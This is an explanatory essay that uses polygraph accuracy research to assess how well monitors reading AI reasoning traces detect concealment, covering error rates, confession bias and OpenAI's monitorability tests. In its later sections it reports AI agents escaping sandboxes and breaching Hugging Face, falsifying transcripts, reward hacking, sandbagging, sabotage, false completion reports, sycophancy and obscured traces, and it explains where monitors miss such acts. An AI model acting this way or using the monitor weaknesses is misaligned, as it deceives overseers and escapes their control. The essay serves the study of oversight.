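# What polygraph research implies for monitoring AI reasoning traces for concealment

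## What do the polygraph and the reasoning-trace monitor measure?

In a polygraph test, an examiner questions a person and infers deception from recordings of their breathing, blood pressure, heart rate and skin conductance. Psychologists have studied the method since the First World War, and police departments and security agencies in the United States use it to question suspects and vet staff. Reasoning-trace monitors are much newer. Many AI models write out their working before they answer a question or take an action, and this text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A monitor, usually another language model, reads these traces and flags suspected misconduct or concealment.

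People use the polygraph and the reasoning-trace monitor to infer whether a person or a model intends to hide something. They cannot observe that intention, so they work from a record that reflects it only indirectly. Polygraph researchers have argued for about a century over how much such a record can show. The fullest review of their work is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). A committee of scientists wrote it a few years after the US Department of Energy began testing staff in sensitive positions. The committee's main task was to judge whether the polygraph is valid for screening employees.

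### From interview to verdict

A polygraph examination starts with a pretest interview, which can take from 30 minutes to more than two hours. The examiner explains the procedure, asks about the examinee's medical history and goes over the questions so that both understand the wording the same way. The examiner also tries to convince the examinee that the machine works. A common method is the stimulation test, in which the examinee picks a playing card, or a number between three and seven, and then denies having picked each option in turn while connected to the instrument. The examiner then shows the examinee that the lie stood out. The National Research Council noted that these demonstrations sometimes involve deceiving the examinee. They are meant to strengthen the examinee's expectation of being caught, on the theory that people who expect detection react more when they lie.

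During the test, the examinee wears a blood pressure cuff on the upper arm, electrodes on two fingers or the palm, and bands around the chest and abdomen to measure breathing. The examiner asks a series of yes-or-no questions, usually more than once, and the instrument records the reactions on a chart. Some questions, called "relevant", concern the matter under investigation, while others serve only for comparison. The scorer compares the reactions to the two kinds of question and, on the widely used seven-position scale, gives each comparison a whole number from −3 to +3 (American Polygraph Association, 2022). The total determines whether the result is deceptive, truthful or inconclusive.

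When an examinee reacts strongly to a relevant question, the examiner often discusses it with them. The examiner may say that the examinee seems to have a problem with that topic, ask for an explanation, reword the question and run another chart. The final verdict therefore depends partly on the interview as well as on the sensor readings. FBI officials told the committee that the bureau might reject a job applicant for admitting a felony during the examination, for mentioning something missing from the application form, for behaving as if trying to evade detection, or for a chart that scored as deceptive. Only the last of these reasons clearly depends on physiology.

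### Concern and recognition

The oldest polygraph format pairs a relevant question, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", with an irrelevant one, such as "Is today Monday?" Being asked about the robbery is more alarming than being asked what day it is, even for someone who didn't rob the bank. Most polygraph researchers now consider this format outdated.

The comparison question test is meant to fix the problem by giving innocent people something else to worry about. In a burglary case, the examiner might ask, "Have you ever stolen anything?" In the "probable-lie" version, the examiner steers the examinee towards answering no, assuming that almost everyone has stolen something and that the answer is therefore a lie. In the "directed-lie" version, the examiner tells the examinee to answer falsely. In theory, an innocent examinee lies only on the comparison question and tells the truth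 on the relevant question, the one about the burglary, so the comparison question should produce at least as large a reaction. A guilty examinee lies on both but has far more to lose on the relevant question, so that question should produce the larger reaction. Examiners compare reactions only within one person, because people's bodies respond too differently for absolute levels to be informative.

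The test depends on the examiner's skill in choosing a comparison question that troubles an innocent person more than the accusation does, and a guilty person less. This is difficult because the accusation itself can upset innocent people. The National Research Council gave the example of a weapons scientist who has never spied, but who may well be more disturbed by "Have you committed espionage?" than by a question about taking something that belonged to someone else. The committee also pointed out that mock-crime studies, in which some volunteers commit a staged offence and then lie about it, had produced no independent evidence that the two kinds of question affect innocent and guilty people as the theory requires.

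The psychologist David Lykken devised the concealed information test in 1959 to avoid this dependence on worry. The examiner asks about a detail that only investigators and people with direct knowledge of the event would know, and offers the true answer among false alternatives. For example, the examiner might ask whether a burglar got in through the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. In theory, the test detects recognition, because people show an "orienting response" to things that are significant to them, as when someone at a noisy party hears their own name in another conversation. A person who knows the answer should react most strongly to the true item, while someone who doesn't should react similarly to all five.

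An advantage of this design is that its error rate among people without the information can be calculated. With five alternatives, such a person has a 1/5 chance of reacting most strongly to the true one, and a (1/5)⁵, or 0.00032, chance of doing so on five separate questions in a row. This assumes that the alternatives seem equal to an innocent person, which may not be true. If a killer used a nickel-plated revolver, for example, someone who knows nothing about the murder weapon might still react to questions about handguns because they own an unregistered pistol of another kind.

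The concealed information test detects knowledge rather than lying or guilt, and a bystander who saw the burglary would recognise the window too. The test also needs a known event with unpublicised details. An employer who wants to find out whether any employee has ever passed on secrets has no such details to ask about, and has to use a format that relies on concern.

### Why the bodily signals are ambiguous

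The National Research Council wrote, citing Lykken, that "there is no unique physiological response that indicates deception." Skin conductance rises in response to so many stimuli that it is hard to isolate any one psychological cause. Blood pressure tends to rise during any task that calls for active thought, such as sitting an exam. The measures are often only weakly correlated, and during some tasks heart rate and skin conductance move in opposite directions in the same person, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they all reflect a single state of arousal.

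Fear of a wrongful accusation is the most important innocent cause, and the theories behind the comparison question test explain why. In one theory, liars react because they expect punishment if the lie fails. But an innocent person who thinks the examiner suspects them also expects punishment when asked the same question. Another theory treats the reaction as a conditioned emotional response, which a relevant question sets off by reminding the guilty person of the crime. A victim of a violent crime, or someone who was falsely accused in the past, could respond to the same reminder. The committee added that an examiner who expects guilt may be more hostile and so provoke the reaction that confirms the expectation. These errors are systematic and can recur each time the examiner repeats the question, so averaging over several charts will not remove them.

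There is a logical difficulty as well. Most polygraph experiments measure how often deceptive people show a reaction, P(reaction | deception). An examiner needs the reverse, the probability that a person who shows a reaction is being deceptive:

P(deception | reaction) = P(reaction | deception) × P(deception) / P(reaction)

Each innocent cause of a reaction lowers the probability that a person who reacts is lying. A laboratory result showing that liars react strongly is therefore not enough to show that a person who reacts strongly is lying.

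The National Research Council still expected the polygraph to have some diagnostic value, at least with examinees who haven't been trained to beat it. It judged that tests about specific incidents perform "well above chance, though well below perfection". But because the bodily responses themselves are ambiguous, it expected further work on technique and interpretation to bring only modest gains.

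### How a trace monitor works

A language model produces text in small pieces, each of which depends on the text before it, including the model's own. Its reasoning trace can therefore influence what it does next. When the model works as an agent, running code, browsing the web or using other tools over many steps, it alternates between reasoning and acting. For example, it might write a plan, run a command, read the output and then revise the plan.

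The monitor receives some or all of this transcript and written instructions about what to look for. It may read the agent's actions (its tool calls and their outputs), its reasoning trace, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The monitor then typically gives a suspicion score or a simple verdict. If the score passes a set level, the system can block the agent's next action, alert staff or queue the transcript for human review. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, describes the aim as reading the trace for "the intent to misbehave" and acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

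The monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of how well monitors can read current reasoning models, reports that a weak monitor does better against a strong agent when it has more computing time, especially if it can read the trace. It reports a further improvement when someone asks the agent follow-up questions and gives the monitor the reasoning behind the answers. This questioning is the closest thing in the field to the polygraph examiner's interview. In ordinary trace monitoring, the monitor reads what the agent wrote while working, with no interview or comparison questions.

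By 2026 such monitors were in routine use. In January, *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, noted that companies, governments and third-party organisations already used AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. In November, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) called them the main form of oversight for the agents that developers run inside their own companies. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use). It acknowledges that OpenAI has so far relied on reasoning traces for monitorability.

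OpenAI's account of a July 2026 breach shows what a developer expects of trace monitoring. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at the company escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current trace-monitoring system was not running at the time. OpenAI says the system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI was judging its own system in hindsight, so the claim deserves less weight.

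### Concealment, error and omission

Concealment is only one of a monitor's possible targets. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among what monitoring can reveal. For example, if an agent misreads a file path and deletes the wrong folder, its trace may be wrong about what it was doing without concealing anything.

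Concealment also requires the model to write or act so that an overseer will fail to learn something. The July incident included clear cases. Henry recounts that METR investigators found the agents had looked for ways to fake, alter or erase the transcripts of their own runs, which they expected an automated scorer to check. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsification in places. All of it was small in scale, though METR could not rule out better attempts that it had missed.

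Omission is harder to classify. Suppose a stray hint in a question changes a model's answer, but the trace never mentions the hint. The model may have hidden it, or the hint may have affected the computation inside the network without ever reaching the text, much as a person adding two small numbers writes down only the sum. The two traces could be identical word for word. Such an experiment shows that the trace is incomplete, but calling it concealment requires further evidence, such as an earlier passage in which the model plans to leave the hint out, or a tendency to omit it only when the model has reason to think someone is reading.

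Polygraph examiners face a similar problem. A person who misremembers is not lying, and the National Research Council observed that examinees may believe they are lying when their answers are true, or believe they are telling the truth when their answers are false. Suppose an examiner asks two employees whether they have ever given classified information to an unauthorised person, and both once carried a badly wrapped report outside a secure area for a minute. One might react to the memory while the other feels nothing. Researchers can't say whether the test was right about either employee until someone decides whether that lapse counts. They also need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who was deceptive, to judge the results.

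### How to measure a detector

Both instruments produce a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which a case counts as suspicious. At any given threshold, sensitivity is the share of deceptive cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. The table applies three thresholds to 100 deceptive and 100 honest cases, using the National Research Council's worked figures for a hypothetical test of fairly good accuracy. Some counts include half cases because they are averages.

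| Threshold | Deceptive cases flagged | Deceptive cases missed | Honest cases flagged | Honest cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Friendly" (flags few) | 50 | 50 | 12 | 88 |
| Balanced | 72.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 72.5 |
| "Suspicious" (flags many) | 88 | 12 | 50 | 50 |

Every row shows the same test at a different threshold. Moving from the friendly to the suspicious setting catches 38 more deceivers but also puts 38 more honest people under suspicion. Reporting a sensitivity of 88% without the false positive rate would omit half of the result.

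To compare tests independently of the threshold, one can plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the accuracy index, A. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive case above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the test in the table, A is 0.8. Some researchers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of honest cases correctly passed. Unlike A, balanced accuracy changes with the threshold. It is 72.5% in the middle row of the table and 69% in the other two.

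The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are deceptive. The table uses 50%, which simplifies the arithmetic but is unlike most settings where a monitor would be used. The base rate does not affect sensitivity or the false positive rate, but it does affect the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are deceptive. At the suspicious threshold, the detector flags 138 cases, of which 88 are deceptive, so the positive predictive value is about 64%. It would be lower if the base rate were lower.

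Setting the threshold is a policy choice about which mistakes are worse, but the committee found that the agencies using the polygraph showed little awareness of this. It also worried that examiners could shift the threshold without saying so, by conducting a test in a way that produced stronger or weaker reactions. The wording of a monitor's instructions could have a similar effect. If a developer tells the monitor to assume the worst, all of its scores may rise while the official threshold stays the same.

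### How far the comparison goes

In the National Research Council's account of the polygraph's theory, lying causes psychological arousal, which causes bodily arousal, which the instrument records and the examiner uses to judge whether the person is lying. The monitor relies on a similar sequence. The model has an aim that it means to hide, the aim enters its reasoning, the reasoning appears in the trace, and the monitor detects it there. Either inference fails if any step does. The polygraph's weakest step is inferring lying from arousal, because arousal has many other causes. For the monitor, the doubtful step is whether the reasoning appears in the trace.

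The two records also differ in whether they can contribute to the behavior being investigated. A racing pulse plays no part in telling a lie, and a calm person can tell the same lie. A reasoning trace may contribute. If an agent plans a long break-in step by step in its trace, and each step draws on what it wrote before, the text helps cause the break-in, and anyone reading it is reading the plan. Researchers are still testing how far hard tasks require a model to write out its reasoning. To the extent that they do, a trace is better evidence than any polygraph chart. Where a model can manage without writing, its trace is more like the examinee's spoken answer than the chart, because the model may be able to choose what goes into it.

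A trace also has subject matter, whereas a chart shows only that a question about espionage, for example, produced a reaction, not why. In a trace, an agent might name the file it intends to alter and the log entry it intends to remove, and an investigator can check both against what the agent did. This evidence is closer to the concealed information test than to the comparison question test, because it depends on details that an innocent agent would have had no reason to produce. Much of what a monitor reads will be vaguer. An agent working on fraud detection may write a lot about deception and avoiding getting caught, and a monitor that reacts to the vocabulary will flag it, just as an examiner can mistake an innocent person's fear for guilt.

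## How accurate is the polygraph?

The National Research Council's committee collected 217 research reports describing 194 separate studies, of which 57 met its criteria. A study had to include both guilty and innocent people, establish independently who was guilty, use scorers who didn't know, and report enough figures to calculate accuracy. The committee thought relatively few of the 57 were good enough to win funding from the main US science agencies. Nearly all of the 57 concerned specific-incident tests, which ask about one known event, so they provide little evidence about screening.

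### What the studies found

Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. The National Research Council analysed 52 laboratory datasets covering 3,099 examinations, with a median of 48 people per dataset. The participants were mainly students, military trainees and other volunteers who had not been trained to beat the test. The median accuracy index (A) was 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

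Only seven field datasets, covering 582 tests, met the committee's standards. Researchers took charts from the case files of police forces and polygraph examiners and compared them with confessions or other strong evidence. Median accuracy was slightly higher than in the laboratory, but with so few datasets the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Datasets | Number | Median A | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
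| All laboratory | 52 | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.91 (middle half) |
| Laboratory, comparison question test | 37 | 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.90 (middle half) |
| Laboratory, concealed information test | 13 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.96 (middle half) |
| Field | 7 | 0.89 | 0.71 to almost 1 (full range) |

The committee warned against reading these figures as percentages of correct verdicts, because the percentage correct also depends on the decision threshold and the base rate. Under the assumptions behind the committee's hypothetical test, a test with an A of 0.86 and a balanced threshold would correctly classify about 78% of liars and 78% of honest people. With an A of 0.89, it would correctly classify about 81% of each group.

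The concealed information test scored slightly higher than the comparison question test, as its supporters would expect. But the difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank when the committee compared means instead of medians. The committee called the evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive".

The results also varied widely. Among studies in which the test wrongly flagged about 10% of honest people, the share of liars it caught ranged from 43% to 100%. Where it wrongly flagged 30%, that share still ranged from about 64% to 100%. Small samples explain some of this variation but not all. The committee found that sample size, study quality, funding source and date didn't account for the differences. If anything, newer studies reported slightly lower accuracy than older ones. An agency that uses the polygraph therefore can't tell from this research whether its own tests are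 closer to the best results or the worst.

### Why the committee expected worse in practice

The committee believed that even the middle range of 0.81 to 0.91 probably overstated how well specific-incident tests work in the field. One reason was a comparison with medicine, where new diagnostic tests seldom perform as well in general use as in early trials. Developers usually try a test first on patients whose condition is clear-cut, with expert staff and well-kept equipment. Ordinary clinics then use it on people with milder symptoms or several illnesses. Polygraph experiments have the same advantages as early trials. It is clear whether each participant committed the mock crime, the examiner is usually better trained than most, and the test takes place soon after the event, before participants have had time to forget it or get used to denying it.

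Participants in experiments also have little to lose, and the effect of this is harder to judge. Higher stakes could make the test more accurate by strengthening liars' reactions, or less accurate by making innocent suspects more afraid of a false accusation. Only one of the laboratory studies the committee reviewed had stakes that mattered to participants' lives outside the polygraph room, and it was too small to be useful.

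Field studies involve real suspects and real consequences, but they have other weaknesses. Examiners usually know something about the case beforehand, and having a second person score the chart without knowing the case can't undo the effect of the examiner's expectations on the suspect's reactions. The committee found no field experiments, meaning studies in which researchers deliberately varied part of a real examination to measure its effect. Researchers had instead reviewed old files and relied on whatever evidence of guilt or innocence the police had obtained.

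People who had worked on the committee's study later argued in *The Limits of the Polygraph* (Issues in Science and Technology) that accuracy in the field is almost certainly lower than the published estimates, but that the research gives no way of telling how much lower.

### How confessions inflate accuracy

Much of the evidence of guilt in field studies comes from confessions, and the polygraph test itself often leads to them. To see why this matters, suppose a polygraph chart contains no information about guilt, so the verdict is no better than a coin flip. Examiners test 100 guilty suspects, and 50 fail. The police interrogate those 50, and 25 confess. Nobody questions the 50 who passed, so none of them confesses.

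A researcher who wants to know how well the test worked needs suspects who were certainly guilty. Only the 25 who confessed qualify, and all 25 failed the test. The researcher would therefore calculate a sensitivity of 100%, although the true figure is 50%. More confessions would not correct the error. If 45 of the 50 had confessed, the researcher would still calculate 100%.

The National Research Council worked through a less extreme case, in which some of the people who pass also confess. Of 300 guilty suspects, 200 fail the test and 100 pass. Sixty of those who fail (30%) confess, as do 10 of those who pass (10%). A study based on these 70 confessions would put the test's sensitivity at 86% (60 of 70), although the test caught only 67% of the guilty suspects (200 of 300).

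The size of the error depends on how much more likely suspects are to confess after failing than after passing. If s is the true sensitivity and those who fail are k times as likely to confess, then:

apparent sensitivity = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

With k = 3, as in the committee's example, a true sensitivity of 80% would appear as 92%. The error disappears only when k = 1, meaning the test result has no effect on who confesses, but examiners use the polygraph partly because failing it encourages confessions.

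Relying on confessions can hide mistakes about innocent people as well. The psychologist William Iacono, one of the polygraph's best-known academic critics, explained how in *Forensic "Lie Detection"* (2001). When there are several suspects, examiners tend to test them one at a time until someone fails. If that person confesses, the confession also clears the suspects who passed earlier, and the study records a series of correct verdicts. If the person who failed is innocent and doesn't confess, the error never enters the study.

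Researchers usually have a second examiner rescore the charts without knowing the facts of the case, but this doesn't help much. In a study of 267 charts, the new scores agreed closely with those of the original police examiners, with a reliability of 0.93. Blind rescoring therefore mostly reproduces the original verdicts, and the wrong verdicts have already dropped out of the set of cases being rescored.

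Iacono and a colleague tried to avoid the problem in a study with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, published in 1991. They chose cases in which nobody had confessed after the polygraph test and looked for confessions that emerged as the investigation continued. The comparison question test had been right about only 57% of the suspects who turned out to be innocent. The study had no figure for guilty suspects, because the police generally stopped investigating once someone had failed the test. This was one study in one country, but Iacono wrote ten years later that no other field study had tried to remove the bias.

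AI developers could make the same mistake with reasoning-trace monitors. If staff investigate only the transcripts a monitor flags, every case of concealment they confirm will be one the monitor caught. To find out what it misses, they would also have to check a sample of unflagged transcripts, using evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor's verdict.

### The profession's case

The American Polygraph Association, a professional body for examiners, responded to the National Research Council's report partly by setting accuracy standards for its members. From 2012, techniques used to produce evidence for court had to average at least 90% accuracy. A committee of the association surveyed the research to see which techniques qualified. The resulting paper, *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, 2011), combined 38 studies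 covering 3,723 examinations. Comparison question tests about a single issue gave the right verdict an estimated 89% of the time (95% confidence interval 83% to 95%). For all techniques together, the figure was 87%.

The association's 89% and the National Research Council's median of 0.89 for field studies measure different things. The 89% is the share of verdicts that were correct, and it excludes inconclusive results, which made up 11% of the single-issue tests. Out of 100 such tests, about 79 would give a correct verdict, 10 a wrong one and 11 no verdict.

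Gougler and colleagues acknowledged some weaknesses in the research. The committee excluded two techniques with reported accuracy of 99.4% from its averages. The developers of these techniques had both run studies and taken part in them. In one study of only 12 people, the researchers had removed one of the six truthful participants for making a false confession. Including the results for these techniques would have raised the overall average. The committee also accepted that relying on confessions might inflate accuracy, and noted that a study using only cases confirmed by confession had produced nearly perfect results.

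A later and larger review, *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021), supports the profession's position. It covered 138 datasets containing 11,053 decisions, including 59 datasets that appeared too late for the National Research Council to include. The review measured accuracy as the correlation between actual guilt and the test result, counting inconclusive results as halfway between truthful and deceptive. The average correlation was 0.69, which was converted to an A of 0.91. In 11 studies with results close to the median, 86% of verdicts were correct, excluding inconclusive ones. People who try to detect lies without an instrument are right about 54% of the time.

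Honts and colleagues also found that the test did better in the field (a correlation of 0.76) than in the laboratory (0.64). They concluded that experiments, if anything, underestimate field accuracy, and suggested that the higher stakes in real cases help the test work. *Does the polygraph work*, an undated article prepared for the British Polygraph Society, treats this as settling the argument about laboratory and field evidence.

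The data don't settle whether higher stakes make the polygraph more accurate. Nearly all the studies with real-world stakes were field studies, and most of those established guilt through confessions. Higher stakes and biased selection would both raise the field figure, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The laboratory experiments are a cleaner test of motivation because the researchers knew who was guilty. The average correlation was 0.66 in experiments that offered participants an incentive and 0.61 in those that didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

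### The critics' reply

In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), Iacono and the psychologist Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research published since the National Research Council's report. They concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the test's error rate was still unknown. They also accused the polygraph's supporters of misrepresenting the report as evidence that the test is at least 90% accurate.

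This complaint has some basis. Honts and colleagues list the National Research Council's report among reviews that "generally produced overall accuracy estimates of over 85%". The report gave a median accuracy index of 0.86 but warned readers not to treat the index as a percentage of correct verdicts.

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar also used a version of the coin-flip argument to show that field studies could report high accuracy for a test that didn't work. Honts and Thurber published their own reply in the journal *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). According to *Does the polygraph work*, they objected that no study of the comparison question test has ever found chance-level accuracy. They also called the confession rate in Iacono's example arbitrary, since one US Department of Defense programme had obtained relevant admissions after more than 90% of failed tests.

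Neither objection refutes the argument. If selection by confession makes even a useless test look accurate, we would expect high published figures whether or not the test works. The confession rate among people who fail doesn't matter much, because the error comes from the difference between those who fail and those who pass. Laboratory experiments show that the test beats chance, and Iacono and Ben-Shakhar accept this. Their argument is about how far it beats chance with real suspects.

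In 1996, Honts compared cases confirmed by confession with cases confirmed by independent evidence and found no difference in accuracy. This is some reassurance that relying on confessions doesn't bias the accuracy estimates, although police may also look harder for independent evidence against a suspect who has failed the test.

Two more recent field studies avoided relying on confessions by testing pairs of people who had given contradictory accounts of the same event, so one of them had to be lying. An accurate test should usually fail one member of each pair and pass the other. If it is right 90% of the time about each person, and its errors are independent, it will do this in 82% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Honts and colleagues report correlations of 0.80 and 0.72 for the two studies, about as high as for the other field studies.

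Results like these are hard to explain if confessions account for most of the polygraph's apparent accuracy. But estimates based on pairs assume that the two verdicts are independent. An examiner who tests both people and has just failed the first has good reason to expect the second to pass. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar disputed the method used in one of the studies, by the Israeli researcher Avital Ginton. *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique* defends the method.

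### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree that the comparison question test distinguishes liars from honest people better than chance, but disagree about whether anyone can reliably estimate its accuracy in real investigations. Honts and colleagues think the agreement between laboratory and field results justifies a high estimate. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar think both kinds of study have such serious flaws that the agreement between their results proves little.

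The risk to innocent people is the most important part of this disagreement, and on this point the profession's own figures partly support the critics. Gougler and colleagues found that every technique they reviewed detected deceptive people at rates above chance, but the evidence was too weak to show that every technique could clear truthful people at rates above chance. In the 11 typical studies that Honts and colleagues examined, the test was correct more often for guilty people than for innocent people, and it was inconclusive for 18.3% of innocent people and 10% of guilty people.

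Supporters cite records of wrongful convictions. Among exonerees who had taken a polygraph test before their conviction, 62.9% of the tests had supported their innocence. This is well short of 90%, but it probably understates the polygraph's accuracy for innocent suspects as a whole. Suspects who pass may never face trial, so those who fail are likely to be overrepresented among the wrongly convicted.

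Scientists outside the profession have tended to side with the critics. In the 1990s, Iacono and the psychologist David Lykken surveyed members of the Society for Psychophysiological Research and fellows of a division of the American Psychological Association. Only about a third thought the comparison question test was scientifically sound, and about a quarter would have allowed its results in court. Two earlier surveys of the society had seemed more favourable, with about 61% agreeing that polygraph interpretation was a useful diagnostic tool alongside other information. Iacono objected that the question hadn't mentioned the comparison question test or its use in court. *Lie Detection: What Works?*, a more recent review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, concludes that physiological methods detect lies better than people can by watching behaviour, but fall well short of the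 legal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt".

Honts and colleagues themselves called the field studies' methods "surprisingly and disturbingly invariant" and wanted researchers to try new ones. The National Research Council had already suggested several. Examiners could record when each admission came, so that researchers could tell whether it followed an accusation based on the chart. Researchers could also show examiners a recording from a different person, to see how much the examiners' verdicts depended on the examinee's reactions. Or they could train actors to lie or tell the truth and send them to real examiners as job applicants, so that the researchers would know beforehand who would lie.

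## How accurate are reasoning-trace monitors?

AI researchers can run experiments that polygraph researchers could only propose. They can give a model the same task hundreds of times, change one sentence in the task, or train the model to hide something specific, and then check whether a monitor detects it. It is harder for them to establish that a false answer was a lie rather than a mistake, so any accuracy figure for a monitor depends on how the researchers dealt with this problem.

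In December 2026, UK AISI still described the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". Most available figures come from a set of tests built by OpenAI and a study by UK AISI researchers.

### Three ways to test a monitor

*Monitoring Monitorability* examines whether a monitor can predict a particular fact about what a model did, such as whether it cheated. The answer depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a model reasons openly in French and the monitor can't read French, the monitor will fail even though the trace contains everything it needs. The paper's evaluation suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The evaluations follow three designs.

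In an intervention test, researchers ask a model the same question many times, with and without an extra piece of information, such as a note saying that a Stanford professor favours answer D on a multiple-choice question. If the model picks D much more often with the note, the note must explain the difference, and the monitor has to find signs of its influence in the trace. More realistic versions add a patient's own diagnosis to a set of medical notes, or tell the model that the user is one of the people in a personal dispute it has to judge.

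The difficulty is that nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options, so it picks D 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks D in 85% of runs (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25). The hint caused 94% of those D answers (0.80/0.85), but the researchers see only the two overall rates. From these they can calculate the smallest share that the hint must have caused:

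(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71

A monitor gets a perfect sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of the D answers, regardless of which ones it flags. In this example, it could miss a quarter of the answers that the hint caused and still get a perfect score.

Process tests use problems that have only a few routes to the right answer. In one physics question, a muon travels 1,000 metres in a lifetime of two microseconds, and the model has to find its speed. Experts listed three routes, one of which uses the Lorentz factor from special relativity. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly took one of these routes, and the monitor should be able to find that route in the trace. This design can't measure false alarms, because researchers have no clear set of cases in which the monitor should find nothing. Even a model that answers wrongly may have followed a valid route and made an arithmetic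 mistake.

Outcome-property tests are the closest to real monitoring for misconduct. For example, a model may get a programming task with a speed requirement that no legitimate program can meet. If its program passes anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect it. In another test, OpenAI told a model to sabotage code while doing an ordinary task, and hid that instruction from the monitor. In a third, the model's tools always failed, and the researchers looked for false reports that it had finished the work.

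### How OpenAI scores the monitor

OpenAI's score, called g-mean², multiplies sensitivity by the share of honest cases that the monitor correctly passes:

g-mean² = sensitivity × (1 − false positive rate)

OpenAI wanted a score that would not change simply because one model cheated more often than another. F1, a common alternative, combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, so it falls as cheating becomes rarer even if the monitor's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of cheating cases and 99% of honest cases has a g-mean² of 0.98 at any base rate.

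This scale gives lower scores than balanced accuracy. A coin flip scores 0.25 and a monitor that flags everything scores 0, although both have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph test, which classified 72.5% of each group correctly at its balanced threshold, would score 0.53. Process tests have no honest cases, so OpenAI sets the second factor to 1, which makes the score equal to the sensitivity.

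### What the trace adds

OpenAI compared monitors given only the trace, only the actions and final answer, or everything. The trace-only monitor did much better than the one given only actions and answers. Monitors given everything generally did best.

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI found the same pattern for reward hacking, in which a model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task. A monitor given both the trace and the actions was far more effective than one given only the actions. It could be very hard to find a planted bug in 10,000 lines of new code, but easy to notice that the agent repeatedly writes "Let's hack" in its trace.

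Monitors also did better with longer traces. Their scores were generally low when they had only short traces or only the model's actions.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of concealment. In most of the outcome-property tests, the missed cases that OpenAI examined seemed to be labelling errors. The exception was the test with broken tools, where some false reports left no sign in the trace. A model doesn't need to plan to claim falsely that it has finished a job, so its trace may not mention the lie. Monitors were also very poor at detecting when a model sided with a user in a personal dispute to please that user. These results suggest that trace monitors are weakest on dishonesty that takes little thought.

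OpenAI also checked whether its evaluations would detect a loss of information in the traces. It rewarded one model for writing traces that made its later actions hard to predict. The model's traces became much shorter, some consisting of filler such as the word "Weasel", and its score fell sharply. The researchers penalised another model for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. This model's score fell in only one of the 13 evaluations, so a developer who ran just a few of them could easily have missed the change.

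OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the three outside models. However, all the monitors were also OpenAI models, which may interpret traces from related models more accurately. The researchers left out several leading models, including the Gemini 3 and Claude 4 series, because their developers released only summaries of the reasoning.

These results are for models from 2025. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues, who test new models at UK AISI before release, reported that many of the properties that let people monitor agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

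### Faults in the tests

Some errors in the suite make monitors look worse than they are. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, corrected one when they released most of the datasets. The error affected a test for sandbagging, or deliberately giving wrong answers, in which researchers tell a model that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of dangerous subjects. Late in one training run, the monitor's score appeared to fall, as though the model had begun to hide its sandbagging.

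The model had largely stopped sandbagging. The researchers ran each question 30 times with the warning and 30 times without it. Even if the warning had no effect, on about half the questions the model would by chance give more wrong answers with the warning than without it. The original method kept all of those questions, so it penalized the monitor for not flagging honest mistakes as sandbagging. The new method uses 60% of the runs to choose questions on which the warning has a clear effect, and scores the monitor on the other 40%. With this correction, too few questions qualified late in training for the researchers to report a score.

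Outside researchers found that strict selection also excludes most questions. When they ran the released hint tests on three sets of maths and science questions with three fairly small models, between 3% and 24% of the questions qualified on average, depending on the model and the question set. Different questions can also qualify for different models, so two models' scores may not be comparable.

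The same researchers found that some of the "impossible" programming tasks were possible. OpenAI had set the length limits by dividing the length of a reference solution by a random factor. In one task, this turned a 1,317-character solution into a 96-character limit, and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid program in 93 characters. OpenAI's rule would label this program as cheating, so a monitor that correctly found nothing wrong would be marked as wrong. In another task, the limit was only 20 characters, which the model treated as a mistake and changed in the test file. When the researchers counted only hacks without a reasonable justification as cheating, the monitor's score on the length tasks rose by about 17 percentage points.

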